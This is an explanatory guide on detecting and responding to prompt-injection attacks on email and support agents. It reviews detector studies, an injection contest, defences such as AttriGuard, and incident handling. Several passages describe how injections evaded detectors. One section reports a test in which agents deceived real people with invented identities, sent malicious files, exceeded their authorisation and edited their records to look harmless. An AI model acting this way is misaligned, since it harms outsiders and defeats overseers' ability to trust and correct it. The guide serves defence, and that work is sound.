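Records are only useful if something prompts a person to read them. At Instagram the takeovers continued for 45 days before Meta discovered them. An organisation can look for manipulation in six places, and if it checks only one, it will miss attacks that it might have found in another. The last column of the table covers the cases described so far.

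| Where to look | What it can catch | What it misses | Cases first noticed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Planted instructions, before the agent acts | Text that reads like normal mail; lies about identity | The two email campaigns of October 2026 |
| Planned tool call | An action that the user's request does not explain | A request from an impostor | None known |
| Outgoing message or changed record | Private data leaving; a suspicious new address | False summaries | None known |
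| Many sessions together | Slow leaks and repeated misuse | A single well-chosen attack | None known |
| Decoys | Bulk searching and theft | Theft of one named person's data | None known |
| Reports from users and researchers | Flaws and harm that the software overlooked | Harm that nobody can see | Instagram (probably), EchoLeak, ServiceNow and most others |

### The incoming message

The easiest defence to install is a detector, usually a small model that reads each email or tool result before the agent does and flags anything that looks like an injection. Its recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The operator can raise recall by accepting more false positives, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

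In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the tool results that agents receive in two simulations, AgentDojo (office work, banking and travel) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). At their default settings, the detectors flagged from 0% to 93% of harmless results. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest risk score to a short message confirming a password change. Because a task involves several tool results and one alarm can stop it, PIGuard would have blocked about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks when no attack was under way.

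Liu then set every detector to a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public test built from emails, tables and computer code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. It also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not. Its detection rate depended on whether the surrounding text resembled its training data.

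Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent simulations, was trained on text that looked like tool results. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. These figures are optimistic, because the attacks were fixed and a real attacker could revise a message until the detector missed it. An organisation choosing a detector should therefore test it on its own agent's tool results, starting with harmless ones, which are easy to collect.

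No text detector can catch a lie that looks like an ordinary request, such as the ones the Instagram attackers typed.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest that produced the largest public collection of attacks on an email agent. Microsoft researchers organised the contest with others, and 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. In each scenario the user asked the assistant for something harmless, such as a summary of recent mail. To win, an attacker's email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Participants knew which defences they faced. Before the second round, the organisers strengthened those defences and blocked emails that repeated or paraphrased earlier attacks.

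In September 2026, *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin) measured how far the submissions got.

| Stage | First round (370,724 submissions) | Second round (90,916 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| The email got past the defence | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| The assistant called the tool for sending mail | 11.11% | 6.31% |
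| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The third row includes emails that a detector had already flagged, because the contest also recorded what the model would have done with those. In the first round, the assistant called the tool for about 19% of the flagged emails and 4% of the others. Apparently, few attackers could write text that was forceful enough to sway the model but mild enough to escape detection.

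Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on the emails that had triggered the tool. Two versions of a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products caught 60% and 68% of the emails from the first round, but 43% and 49% of those from the second. A general language model, prompted to judge whether an email contained an attack, caught 99.4% in the first round and 96.5% in the second.

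The judge's recall came with more false alarms. It flagged 5.0% of 1,000 real emails from the former energy company Enron, while the classifier flagged none. Business email is full of instructions, such as requests to send a report or forward a message, and a detector has to distinguish those meant for the reader from those meant for the reader's assistant. All the defences combined caught 99.8% of the first-round attacks but also flagged 10% of the Enron emails.

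### A detector built around the steps of an attack

Hashmi and colleagues used the contest data to build a detector that predicts whether an email will get past the defence, trigger a tool call, and produce the recipient and content that the attacker wants. The detector also applies fixed rules and compares the user's request with what the email asks for, looking for signs such as a recipient mentioned only in the email. A final formula combines these results into one risk score.

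Because full success was so rare in the contest, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often use a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 50% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 0.5. One that raises no false alarms but finds only 10% of attacks has an F1 score of 0.18.

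Across five test collections, the new detector had a mean F1 of 0.406, which is still low but clearly better than the 0.216 of the best of five ready-made detectors. At the same strict setting, it caught only 2.33% of the 1,272 attacks in another collection, which targeted agents that use tools. A looser setting caught them all but also flagged 27.7% of a set of harmless look-alikes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had no special training for the job, caught 75% of the same attacks, flagged under 2% of the look-alikes, and had a higher mean F1. The new detector's main advantage is its lower cost, since it runs on an organisation's own computers and doesn't need to call a large model for each email.

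NotInject is a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks. A text detector trained on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA flagged 65.2% of them. Adding some of these texts to the training data cut that to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the alarm threshold worked much worse. The detector gave many harmless texts the same high scores as attacks, so a threshold high enough to stop flagging these texts also let most attacks through.

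The 0.6% false alarm rate is encouraging but rests on little evidence. It amounts to one or two false alarms on at most 339 texts, and the training and test texts came from the same collection. Liu's results suggest that the rate could be quite different for an organisation's own mail.

### Why the scores collapsed on later attacks

Hashmi and colleagues' basic text detector predicted which emails would trigger a tool call with an F1 of 0.527 when they trained and tested it on random portions of the contest data. When they trained it on the first round and tested it on the second, its F1 was 0.077. For predicting which emails would achieve full success, its F1 fell from 0.167 to zero, and even the best possible threshold for the second round would have raised it only to 0.024.

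A random split puts variants of the same attack into both the training and the test data, so the detector can do well by recognising familiar wording. The second round blocked old attacks and their paraphrases, which removed that advantage. The organisers had also changed the defences and the assistant's instructions, so an email that would have succeeded in January might have failed in April. Because successes had become rarer, a threshold chosen for the first round no longer suited the second.

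In a sample of the detector's errors in identifying fully successful attacks, 44% were attacks it missed because they resembled ordinary correspondence, often messages confirming a meeting. Half were false alarms on emails that contained obvious signs of an attack but failed at some step. An organisation will face the same problem as attackers change their methods, so it should test a detector on attacks newer than its training data.

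The detector's score held up only for predicting whether a tool call, once made, went to the attacker's address. Its F1 was 0.969 on the random split and 0.939 on the second round. Most of the apparent support this gives for checking recipients comes from how common the outcome was. In the first round, about 84% of the tool calls went to the attacker's address, so a program that answered "yes" every time would have had 100% recall and 84% precision, for an F1 of 0.91. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was only 0.625, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

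The 0.939 also measures a guess made from the text. A deployer doesn't need to guess, because the recipient is written in the tool call and software can compare it with the user's request. Hashmi and colleagues give better evidence that this comparison helps. Adding the checks on action and context raised mean F1 from 0.348 to 0.406, and on BIPIA from 0.183 to 0.732. The checks also made detection less dependent on particular words. When the researchers replaced the contest's address, message and tool name in 500 attacks, recall fell from 92.8% to 91.6% with the checks and from 82.4% to 55.4% for a version that used only text and rules.

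### Microsoft's hunt for hidden instructions

Searching real mail is also difficult because criminals use the same tricks for other purposes. In September 2026 Microsoft reported that the first version of its search for invisible characters in email kept flagging harmless messages with certain flag emojis, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

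When matches surged in February, Microsoft's staff read a sample and found phishing messages about business loans that used the characters to get past spam filters. The sample contained no instructions to an AI. This campaign accounted for about 96% of everything the search flagged. It sent almost nothing at weekends and used the characters heavily until 15 May.

The hunt may have missed hidden instructions in email, because Microsoft read only a sample and the search could find only one way of hiding text. It would have missed the contest entries that read like normal office mail. The hunt does show that a count of suspicious messages can be badly misleading when nobody reads them.

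Microsoft says that ordinary email security checks, such as those on sender reputation and links, flagged over 99% of this campaign's messages without relying on the invisible characters. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes a similar case in which the company's product caught a phishing email with hidden text because the email impersonated a brand, used urgent language and came from a first-time sender. An injection sent from a colleague's hijacked account would show fewer of these signs.

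### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

A low false positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of alarms. The numbers in this example are illustrative. An organisation receives one million messages, of which 10 are attacks on its agent. Its detector has 80% recall and a 0.6% false positive rate. It therefore flags 8 of the 10 attacks and about 6,000 of the 999,990 harmless messages. With A attacks, N harmless messages, recall r and false positive rate f,

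precision = rA / (rA + fN) = 8 / (8 + 6,000) ≈ 0.13%

At two minutes per alarm, staff would need about 200 hours to find eight attacks, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026) warns that a detector with acceptable overall scores may be unsuitable if it blocks too many legitimate prompts.

The organisation can improve precision by looking at what the agent did next. Suppose that after 12 of the 6,000 false alarms and 4 of the 8 real ones, the agent wrote to a recipient its user had never named. If staff review only those cases, they have 16 to read.

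| Method | Real attacks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 8 | 6,000 | 0.13% | 80% |
| Detector, then recipient check | 4 | 12 | 25% | 40% |

One alarm in four is now real, and the review takes about half an hour. But the organisation finds only 4 of the 10 attacks. The detector missed two of the others. In the remaining four, the agent may have ignored the planted text or done something the recipient check does not cover. For example, it could have changed a record, given its user a false summary, leaked data through a web request as in EchoLeak, or sent the attacker's words to someone the user had named.

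The check is especially weak for support agents, whose job is to reply to strangers. When the online shop's agent sent one customer's address to the person who had opened the ticket, that person was an expected recipient. The shop would have to check whose data the message contained as well as who would receive it.

Dropping the detector and checking recipients after every message might catch some of the missed attacks, but it would bring back many false alarms. In the example, the agent wrote to an unnamed recipient after 12 of 6,000 harmless messages, or 0.2%. If the same rate applied to all the harmless mail, staff would have about 2,000 alarms to read.

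Real detectors might do better or worse than this one. At the 5.0% false-alarm rate measured on 1,000 Enron emails, the contest's judge would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million messages. Microsoft's classifier raised none on the same emails, but with a sample of that size, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million.

### The planned tool call

Checking the recipient is a rough way to find out whether the user wanted an action. AttriGuard, a defence He and colleagues built, tests this more directly. Before a tool call runs, AttriGuard has the agent choose its next step again, with the same request and earlier actions but a toned-down version of the retrieved text. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the retrieved text probably caused the original call.

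A language model produces the toned-down version by turning structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports of what a text states. It can also weaken claims that some action is necessary, but it should keep facts such as dates and addresses. If a user asks for a summary of today's mail and a planted message contains an instruction to forward a contract, the second run should still summarise the mail but should have no reason to forward anything.

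He and colleagues define the influence of the retrieved text on a tool call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability if that text could supply facts but not steer the agent. If the two are 90% and 85%, the difference is about 0.06, using natural logarithms, and the user's request is probably enough to explain the call. If they are 90% and 1%, it is 4.5. Commercial models don't normally reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent once on the altered text and looks for an equivalent call. When the tool matches but the details differ, a second model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.

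The agent keeps working from the original text, and AttriGuard uses the altered text only for its check. In a test where the agent worked from the altered text instead, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% in the normal setup.

In the AgentDojo benchmark, AttriGuard stopped every attack from four standard families. An automated attacker that knew how the defence worked then tried up to 200 versions of its attack in each of 61 scenarios. It succeeded in 6.56% of the scenarios with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84% with Meta's Llama 3.3. Three other defences tested on Gemini failed in 29.5% to 82.0% of the scenarios. The attacks that beat AttriGuard all had an aim that could pass for part of the user's task, such as opening a web page for more information. AttriGuard also made tasks take about three times as long.

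Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested AttriGuard on other models in *AgentSentry* and got less favourable results. It wrongly intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks, while an average of 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Bias could explain the difference, since they were promoting their own method, but there are other possible reasons. He and colleagues had excluded 62 attack cases that they considered outside the defence's scope, and the rewriting step may suit some models better than others. If one harmless task in four triggers an alarm, users will soon learn to approve every warning.

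AgentSentry also reruns the agent with cleaned text, but it compares several versions and tracks changes over successive steps. When it detects an attack, it removes the suspicious part and lets the agent continue. None of 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested. AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks and roughly doubled the running time. On longer workflows, in which planted text might affect the agent many steps later, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

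In a test with attacks designed to beat it, AgentSentry also failed to stop 2 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent. In both, the planted text presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, which matters for anyone handling payments or customer details. If a user asks an agent to send a report to the client's new address and an attacker has supplied that address, the user's request explains the action. The false address can only be detected by checking it against a trusted record.

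Both methods also treat the person making the request as trusted, so they don't protect against impersonation. At Instagram, the attacker's own request caused the password reset, so a test of this kind would have allowed it.

### What leaves and what changes

Software can inspect a message just before the agent sends it, or a record just after the agent changes it. In the Salesforce demonstration, for example, the agent changed every customer's email address to one on the same domain. A rule that flagged many addresses suddenly changing to one domain would have exposed this without analyzing the planted text.

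Looking for private data in outgoing text is harder, because a model can reword or encode it. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested several ways of detecting stolen passwords and keys on a small open model. Searching the output for exact matches gave an AUC of 0.73, and comparing meanings gave 0.90. A monitor that read the model's internal activity before the model produced any text reached 0.998, with a 1.5% false positive rate. The test was small, and the researchers knew where the credentials were. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity, so it would have to use the weaker methods.

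Checks on outgoing data must also cover every way data can leave the organisation, including web requests and edits to tickets that outsiders can read. These checks do not catch a false summary, because no data leaves the organisation.

### Patterns across messages and sessions

An attacker can evade checks on single messages by extracting a secret gradually, such as one character of a password per reply, so that no single reply looks dangerous. Chauhan and Revankar's monitor estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret, adds up the estimates over the conversation and blocks further replies once the total passes a limit. In 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, it caught leaks that a turn-by-turn check missed. The estimates are approximate, so an attacker might still extract more than the limit allows. An attacker who opened a new conversation for each character would also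 escape detection unless the monitor linked the sessions.

Comparing sessions can reveal misuse even when every request looks normal. Spread evenly over 45 days, Meta's upper bound of 20,225 users would come to about 450 takeovers a day, which might not stand out among all the password resets at a company of Meta's size. But no reset links should have gone to an address that had never belonged to the account, so a separate daily count of such links could have exposed the flaw in the first week. The count would have to use the addresses on file the day before, in case the assistant had added the attacker's address first.

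Counting events that should never happen is more useful than measuring unusual activity in general, because it does not require deciding what is normal. However, someone must think of these events in advance, and an attack that causes none of them will not show up in the counts.

### Decoys

A decoy is something that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists the traditional kinds as fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds decoy tools, which appear in an agent's list of tools but have no real function. It claims 100% precision for them, on the grounds that no harmless request leads to such a tool. That seems too confident, because models sometimes choose the wrong tool, but a call to a decoy is still worth investigating immediately.

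Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for decoy credentials. If an agent can see m real credentials and k decoys, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the monitor misses a decoy when it leaks. With 3 real credentials, 9 decoys and a β of 2%, the chance is 73.5%. If something in the agent's instructions shows which credential works, the attacker can simply take that one and the protection disappears.

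Decoys among customer records are better at catching bulk theft than the theft of a single record, because there are so many records. If 100 of 100,000 records are decoys, a thief who copies one at random has a 0.1% chance of taking a decoy, while a thief who copies 5,000 at random has a chance of more than 99%. A thief who wants a particular customer's address will probably never touch a decoy. The Instagram attackers wanted attractive usernames, so decoy accounts might have caught them only if the decoys had equally attractive names.

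An agent that searches a whole mailbox will read any decoys in it during normal work, so the alarm should depend on a decoy's contents leaving the organisation or on someone trying to use a decoy credential. Older decoy documents raise an alarm by contacting a server when someone opens them. According to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), this often fails when software strips out active content before a model reads the file.

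There is little evidence on how much decoys help. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system containing decoys with an equally well-protected system without them. The paper is also about AI agents that break into systems, and these agents may react to decoys differently from a manipulated email assistant.

### Reports from users and researchers

Most of the known cases came to light because outsiders told the company or the public. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, AppOmni the ServiceNow flaws, PromptArmor the leaks in Superhuman and Codex, Varonis the flaws in Copilot, and Korman the missing audit entries. At Instagram, hackers published a video of the method on the day Meta discovered the misuse. The exceptions are the October 2026 campaigns, which email security firms found by scanning incoming messages.

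No public case shows a check on tool calls, a pattern across sessions or a decoy catching a real attack on an email or support agent. The evidence for those methods comes from simulations. This does not prove that internal checks are useless, because a company that blocks an attack has little reason to announce it, whereas researchers build their reputations by publishing what they find.

Reports from researchers and users miss some incidents. Researchers concentrate on widely used products, so outsiders may never test a support agent that a company built for itself. Users notice a lost account or a strange message sent in their name, but they can't see that an agent has copied their mail to a stranger. Users who do notice a problem may also be unable to report it. Instagram users who lost their accounts said they could not reach a human at Meta, so complaints that might have revealed the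 problem earlier may have gone unread. An organisation should give users a way to report misuse that does not pass through the agent, because a manipulated agent could close the ticket or summarise it as a routine question.

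## Confirming an incident, stopping the agent and restarting it

An alarm or a complaint shows only that something odd happened. At the online shop, for instance, staff might learn that an email containing customer 882's home address left Dana's account at 09:14. The cause could be a planted instruction, a software fault, a bad decision by the agent, or a thief using Dana's access token, and each needs a different fix.

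Staff should contain an incident without waiting to learn its cause. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whether or not they know the cause. They need to know the cause later, when they decide what to fix before restarting the agent.

### A software fault: Copilot and the confidential emails

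On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their organisations had set a policy to prevent this. Microsoft issued an advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that made Copilot ignore the labels on emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent messages often quote the mail they answer, so Copilot probably processed some incoming confidential mail too. By 20 February a fix had reached most affected customers. TechInformed (2026) reported that Microsoft did not disclose when the defect first appeared, how many organisations it affected or how many emails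 Copilot processed.

Several things mark this as a fault rather than manipulation. The error depended on the folder, not on what any message said. Unrelated customers saw it at about the same time, and no outsider had to send anything. Copilot also gave its summaries to the person who had asked for them, whereas a manipulated agent usually does something that benefits an outsider. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

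An organisation that finds a fault still has to check whether somebody exploited it. At Instagram, attackers exploited a faulty address check. The Copilot bug could also have made an attack like EchoLeak worse by giving the assistant access to confidential emails it should have skipped, though none of the coverage mentions anyone using the bug this way.

Vendors' notices can help to identify a fault, but they can be overlooked. In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack suggests that the alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks because of this bland wording.

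### An agent's own misjudgment: the AI Security Institute's test

An agent can also do harm that neither its user nor an outsider asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered this during its own work in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise run 122 times with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

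In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also sent files and messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent did this to complete the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive people or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. Few support desks would run an agent under such permissive conditions, so the case does not show how often an email agent would do anything similar. OpenAI made a similar point in a reply reported in *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

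In this case, when someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a deployer should keep its records where the agent cannot change them. One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Someone who examined only a later run would have seen outside text followed by a harmful action and might have blamed a criminal's prompt injection. AISI traced the text to another of its own agents because it reviewed the full set of runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them.

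Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame the agent's judgment for something a planted instruction caused. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists "rogue" agents as a type of incident and gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". A planted instruction triggered by a common word would look the same, so an investigator should first search the agent's saved notes and earlier input.

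### A stolen token, and how the evidence differs

A thief with an access token can take data directly, without using the agent. In August 2025, for example, thieves took companies' data with tokens stolen from the sales chatbot Drift. The best sign of such a theft is an action in the mail or ticket system that matches no run of the agent. If the mail server had logged M2 but the full trace contained no run R7, someone other than the agent probably sent M2. The trace could also be incomplete, as Copilot's audit log was in 2025, so staff should first check that it contains other runs from the same few minutes.

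The agent itself may have leaked the token. Under a Microsoft playbook described by TechInformed, investigators respond to alerts for credentials in a model's response by looking for related administrative activity within an hour of the alert. The playbook treats Microsoft's flag for attempts to override a model's rules as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation of one.

| Explanation | What the records should show | What could mislead an investigator |
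|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The recipient or customer in the tool call appears in an outsider's message but not in the user's request | The instruction may have arrived days earlier and stayed in the agent's memory |
| Impersonation | The request itself asks for the action, and the identity check failed or did not exist | A genuine customer with a new email address looks much the same |
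| Software fault | Many users get the same wrong result from unrelated messages, often after an update | An attacker may be exploiting the fault |
| Misjudgment | The action serves the user's task, and no outside text suggested it | The outside text may be missing from the records |
| Stolen token | The mail or ticket system logged an action that matches no run | The agent's own log may have a gap |

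### Why the same message may not produce the same act

If investigators give the agent the suspicious message again and nothing happens, that proves little about what happened the first time. A model will not generally produce the same output twice from the same input, as the Coalition for Secure AI warns, so investigators need the original output. The output varies partly because the software usually picks each token with some randomness. The mailbox or the agent's saved notes may also have changed since the incident, or the vendor may have updated the model or blocked the attack.

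Suppose the agent obeys a certain message in 3% of runs. Ten repeats would all look harmless 74% of the time (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74). To have a 95% chance of seeing the agent obey at least once, staff would need 99 repeats.

Comparing runs with and without the suspicious message is more informative. Staff restore a copy of the original run and replace the real tools with dummies that only record each call, so the test cannot leak anything. They then run the agent 200 times with the suspicious message and 200 times with a harmless one in its place. If the agent tries to email the stranger nine times in the first set and never in the second, the message is almost certainly responsible. If the message made no difference, all nine attempts would fall in the first set in only about one in 560 such comparisons. If the attempts are equally common in both sets, a fault or a misjudgment is more likely.

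Even a clear result shows only what the message can do. The trace from that day is still the evidence for what it did.

### The order of steps for stopping the agent

Published advice conflicts on whether to contain the incident or preserve the records first. Microsoft recommends "containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel, while the Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. The conflict mostly disappears if staff initially preserve only what they can in a few minutes and leave longer tasks, such as exporting a year of logs, until after containment. If the agent is still sending harmful mail and only one person is available, that person should stop the sending first, because removing a permission need not erase any records.

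1. **Preserve the records.** Suspend automatic deletion, then copy the current run, the agent's saved notes, the queue of outgoing mail and the original message. Write down the identifier of each access token for later searches. The remaining steps can alter or erase all of this.
2. **Remove the rights to send, change, pay and save notes.** New harm comes from these rights. Staff should remove them in the mail or ticket system, because telling the agent to stop only adds more text for the model to weigh. They should also block the loading of outside links and images, since EchoLeak took data out that way.
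3. **Remove the right to read.** This comes second because the model's input still contains whatever the agent has already read. An agent that loses its reading rights first can still send that material out.
4. **Revoke the tokens.** This also shuts out anyone who has stolen one. Some tokens keep working until they expire, even after an administrator has cancelled the connection, so staff should try one and confirm that it fails.
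5. **Cancel whatever works without the agent.** This includes queued and scheduled messages, password reset links, file-sharing links, pending refunds and any login the agent created. Meta cancelled its reset links on the day it shut its tool down.
6. **Quarantine the planted text and clear the memory.** Copies may remain in other mailboxes, in tickets and in summaries that the agent wrote. Changing passwords does not remove them, as Varonis found with Copilot.
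7. **Warn the recipients.** Staff should use an account that the agent has never had access to, and say which message to ignore and which link not to open.

Some cases justify a different order. If the evidence points to a stolen token, staff should revoke it as soon as they have noted its identifier, because disabling the agent's tools does not stop the thief from using it. If the agent has paid someone, staff should phone the bank immediately. Staff should send warnings last, because they need the records and the queue to know whom to warn, but still within hours, without waiting to establish the full extent of the incident.

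At the online shop, a well-meaning manager might do all of this backwards. The manager first emails customers a warning from Dana's account. Their replies arrive in a mailbox that the agent still reads, and one comes from the attacker, who now knows that the shop has noticed. The manager then deletes ticket 4127 and clears the agent's notes, destroying the planted text and any evidence that the agent had saved it. Only then does the manager change Dana's password. In some systems the agent's token stays valid after a password change, so an email that the agent scheduled for the afternoon still goes out. The shop has now leaked more data, and it can neither establish the cause nor use the original message to test a repair.

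AISI's response went better. Its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It reviewed the other runs over the following days. It also worked with GitHub, where the agent had proposed its code, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted.

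### What the published guides add

Security teams can use several guides, but none covers the whole sequence from confirming an incident to restarting the agent. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third revision of a standard NIST reference, no longer gives detailed steps for handling an incident. NIST, the US standards agency, says such details change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a single fixed document. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) was written for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI.

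| Guide | Useful for an incident with an agent | Left vague |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Rules for handling evidence; deciding in advance how long a temporary measure may last; checking restored systems before use | Which of an agent's rights to remove, and in what order |
| OWASP | Signs that separate an attack on an AI system from an ordinary break-in; isolating suspicious sessions; replacing keys and tokens | How to deal with queued mail or altered customer records |
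| Coalition for Secure AI | Disabling tools; resetting memory; trying to reproduce the attack; restoring service in phases | Which tools to disable first |
| Microsoft | Goals for the first hour, the first day and the following weeks; monitoring after each stage | How to undo an action, since most of the advice concerns harmful text |

Most of OWASP's repair list covers checking model files, cleaning training data and retraining, none of which a company that rents a commercial model can normally do. The list's advice to replace keys and tokens is more useful to such a company.

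The Coalition for Secure AI gives the most useful guidance on agents, because it sets out separate containment measures for systems with memory, systems that retrieve documents and systems with tools. One of its suggestions for simpler chatbots is to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. This could backfire, because if following the planted text is already the model's most likely response, less randomness will make it do so more often.

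Some organisations let an intruder continue in a controlled environment to gather evidence. NIST, whose list is the only one to cover this practice, advises discussing it with lawyers first and warns that the delay can let the attacker reach other systems. The danger is greater with an email agent, since each further message may expose another customer.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) assumes that nobody can reduce the risk from AI systems to zero, so its framework concentrates on seeing what a system is doing and being able to contain it. Before any incident, an organisation could test its ability to contain an agent by timing how long its staff take to remove the agent's permission to send email.

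### Conditions for restarting

Before the agent runs again, ordinary code should enforce every identity check. For a password reset, the code would send a link only to an address that was on file before the conversation began, and the agent would have no function for skipping this. Staff can test the check by calling the reset function without the model and supplying a stranger's address. If the function accepts it, the check still depends on the model, and the agent should stay off.

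The agent should also return with fewer permissions. The shop could let it read tickets and draft replies for the first week, then send replies to the customer who opened the ticket, and only later issue refunds. Before adding each permission, staff would assume that an attacker could use every tool the agent has, as David C advises, and proceed only if they could accept the result.

The third condition is a retest with the original message, which is why staff had to save it. One clean run is not enough, but if the agent resists in all of 300 runs, the true failure rate for that message and configuration is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Staff should also test reworded versions, because the filter may recognise only the original. They should then repeat the test with the filter off. The agent may obey the message, but its reduced permissions should prevent any harm.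 If they do not, the repair depends entirely on the filter.

Testing also has to continue after the restart. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of repair, with criteria set in advance for ending it. The shop might require two weeks in which the agent doesn't try to email anyone outside the ticket it is handling. The shop should also rerun the saved attack whenever the vendor changes the model.

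### Whether human approval works

The last condition is that a person approves every payment and account change. Critics object that tired or hurried people approve almost anything, and some evidence supports them. In September 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password sent the contractor repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. Microsoft warns that exhaustion damages people's judgment in any long incident, although it gives no measurements. Neither the Uber case nor Microsoft's warning shows how often people wrongly approve an agent's actions.

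In AISI's case, the maintainer refused the malicious code despite pressure from the agent's invented identities, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI concluded that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Dana would also have less reason to be suspicious than the maintainer, who was judging code from strangers. Requests from Dana's own agent would arrive all day, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

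The best reply to the objection is to ask staff to approve fewer actions. If the shop required approval for a reply to each of its 2,000 monthly tickets, staff would face about 90 requests every working day and would soon stop reading them. If it required approval only for refunds and account changes, and these made up 3% of tickets, staff would face about three requests a day.

The approval screen should show the amount, the recipient, and the old and new values, taken directly from the tool call, because a summary written by the agent could contain the attacker's version of events. Before changing a customer's email address, the shop could also notify the old address and wait 24 hours, so that the real customer can object if an employee has approved the change in a hurry.

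## Working out how far an incident reached

Once the agent has stopped, staff have to work out which accounts, people and data the incident reached. This is called scoping. Staff at the online shop know of one email that contained customer 882's home address, but they don't yet know whether other strangers sent similar tickets or whether the agent acted on them.

### The search, step by step

1. Fix the exposure window, which may open long before the first known misuse. For the shop, it opens on the day the agent first had permission both to look up customers and to send email. It closes when staff confirmed that the agent could no longer act, not when they ordered it to stop. If nobody can date the opening, staff should use the earliest date the evidence allows.
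2. List every session in which an outsider could have reached the agent. The list should come from the records of runs, because a list built from alarms contains only what the detector caught. It should include scheduled runs, runs by colleagues' agents that read the same queue, and later runs that loaded notes saved earlier.
3. Search for the known message and its variants. Staff can look for the wording of ticket 4127, its sender, its links and the address it named, in the original messages and not just in the help desk's version. Since attackers reword their messages, staff should also work backwards from the harm, by looking for every email in which the agent sent one customer's data to someone else.
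4. Trace the tool calls that followed, with their arguments and results. If the agent read the message and did nothing harmful but saved a note, the session stays on the list, along with every later session that used the note.
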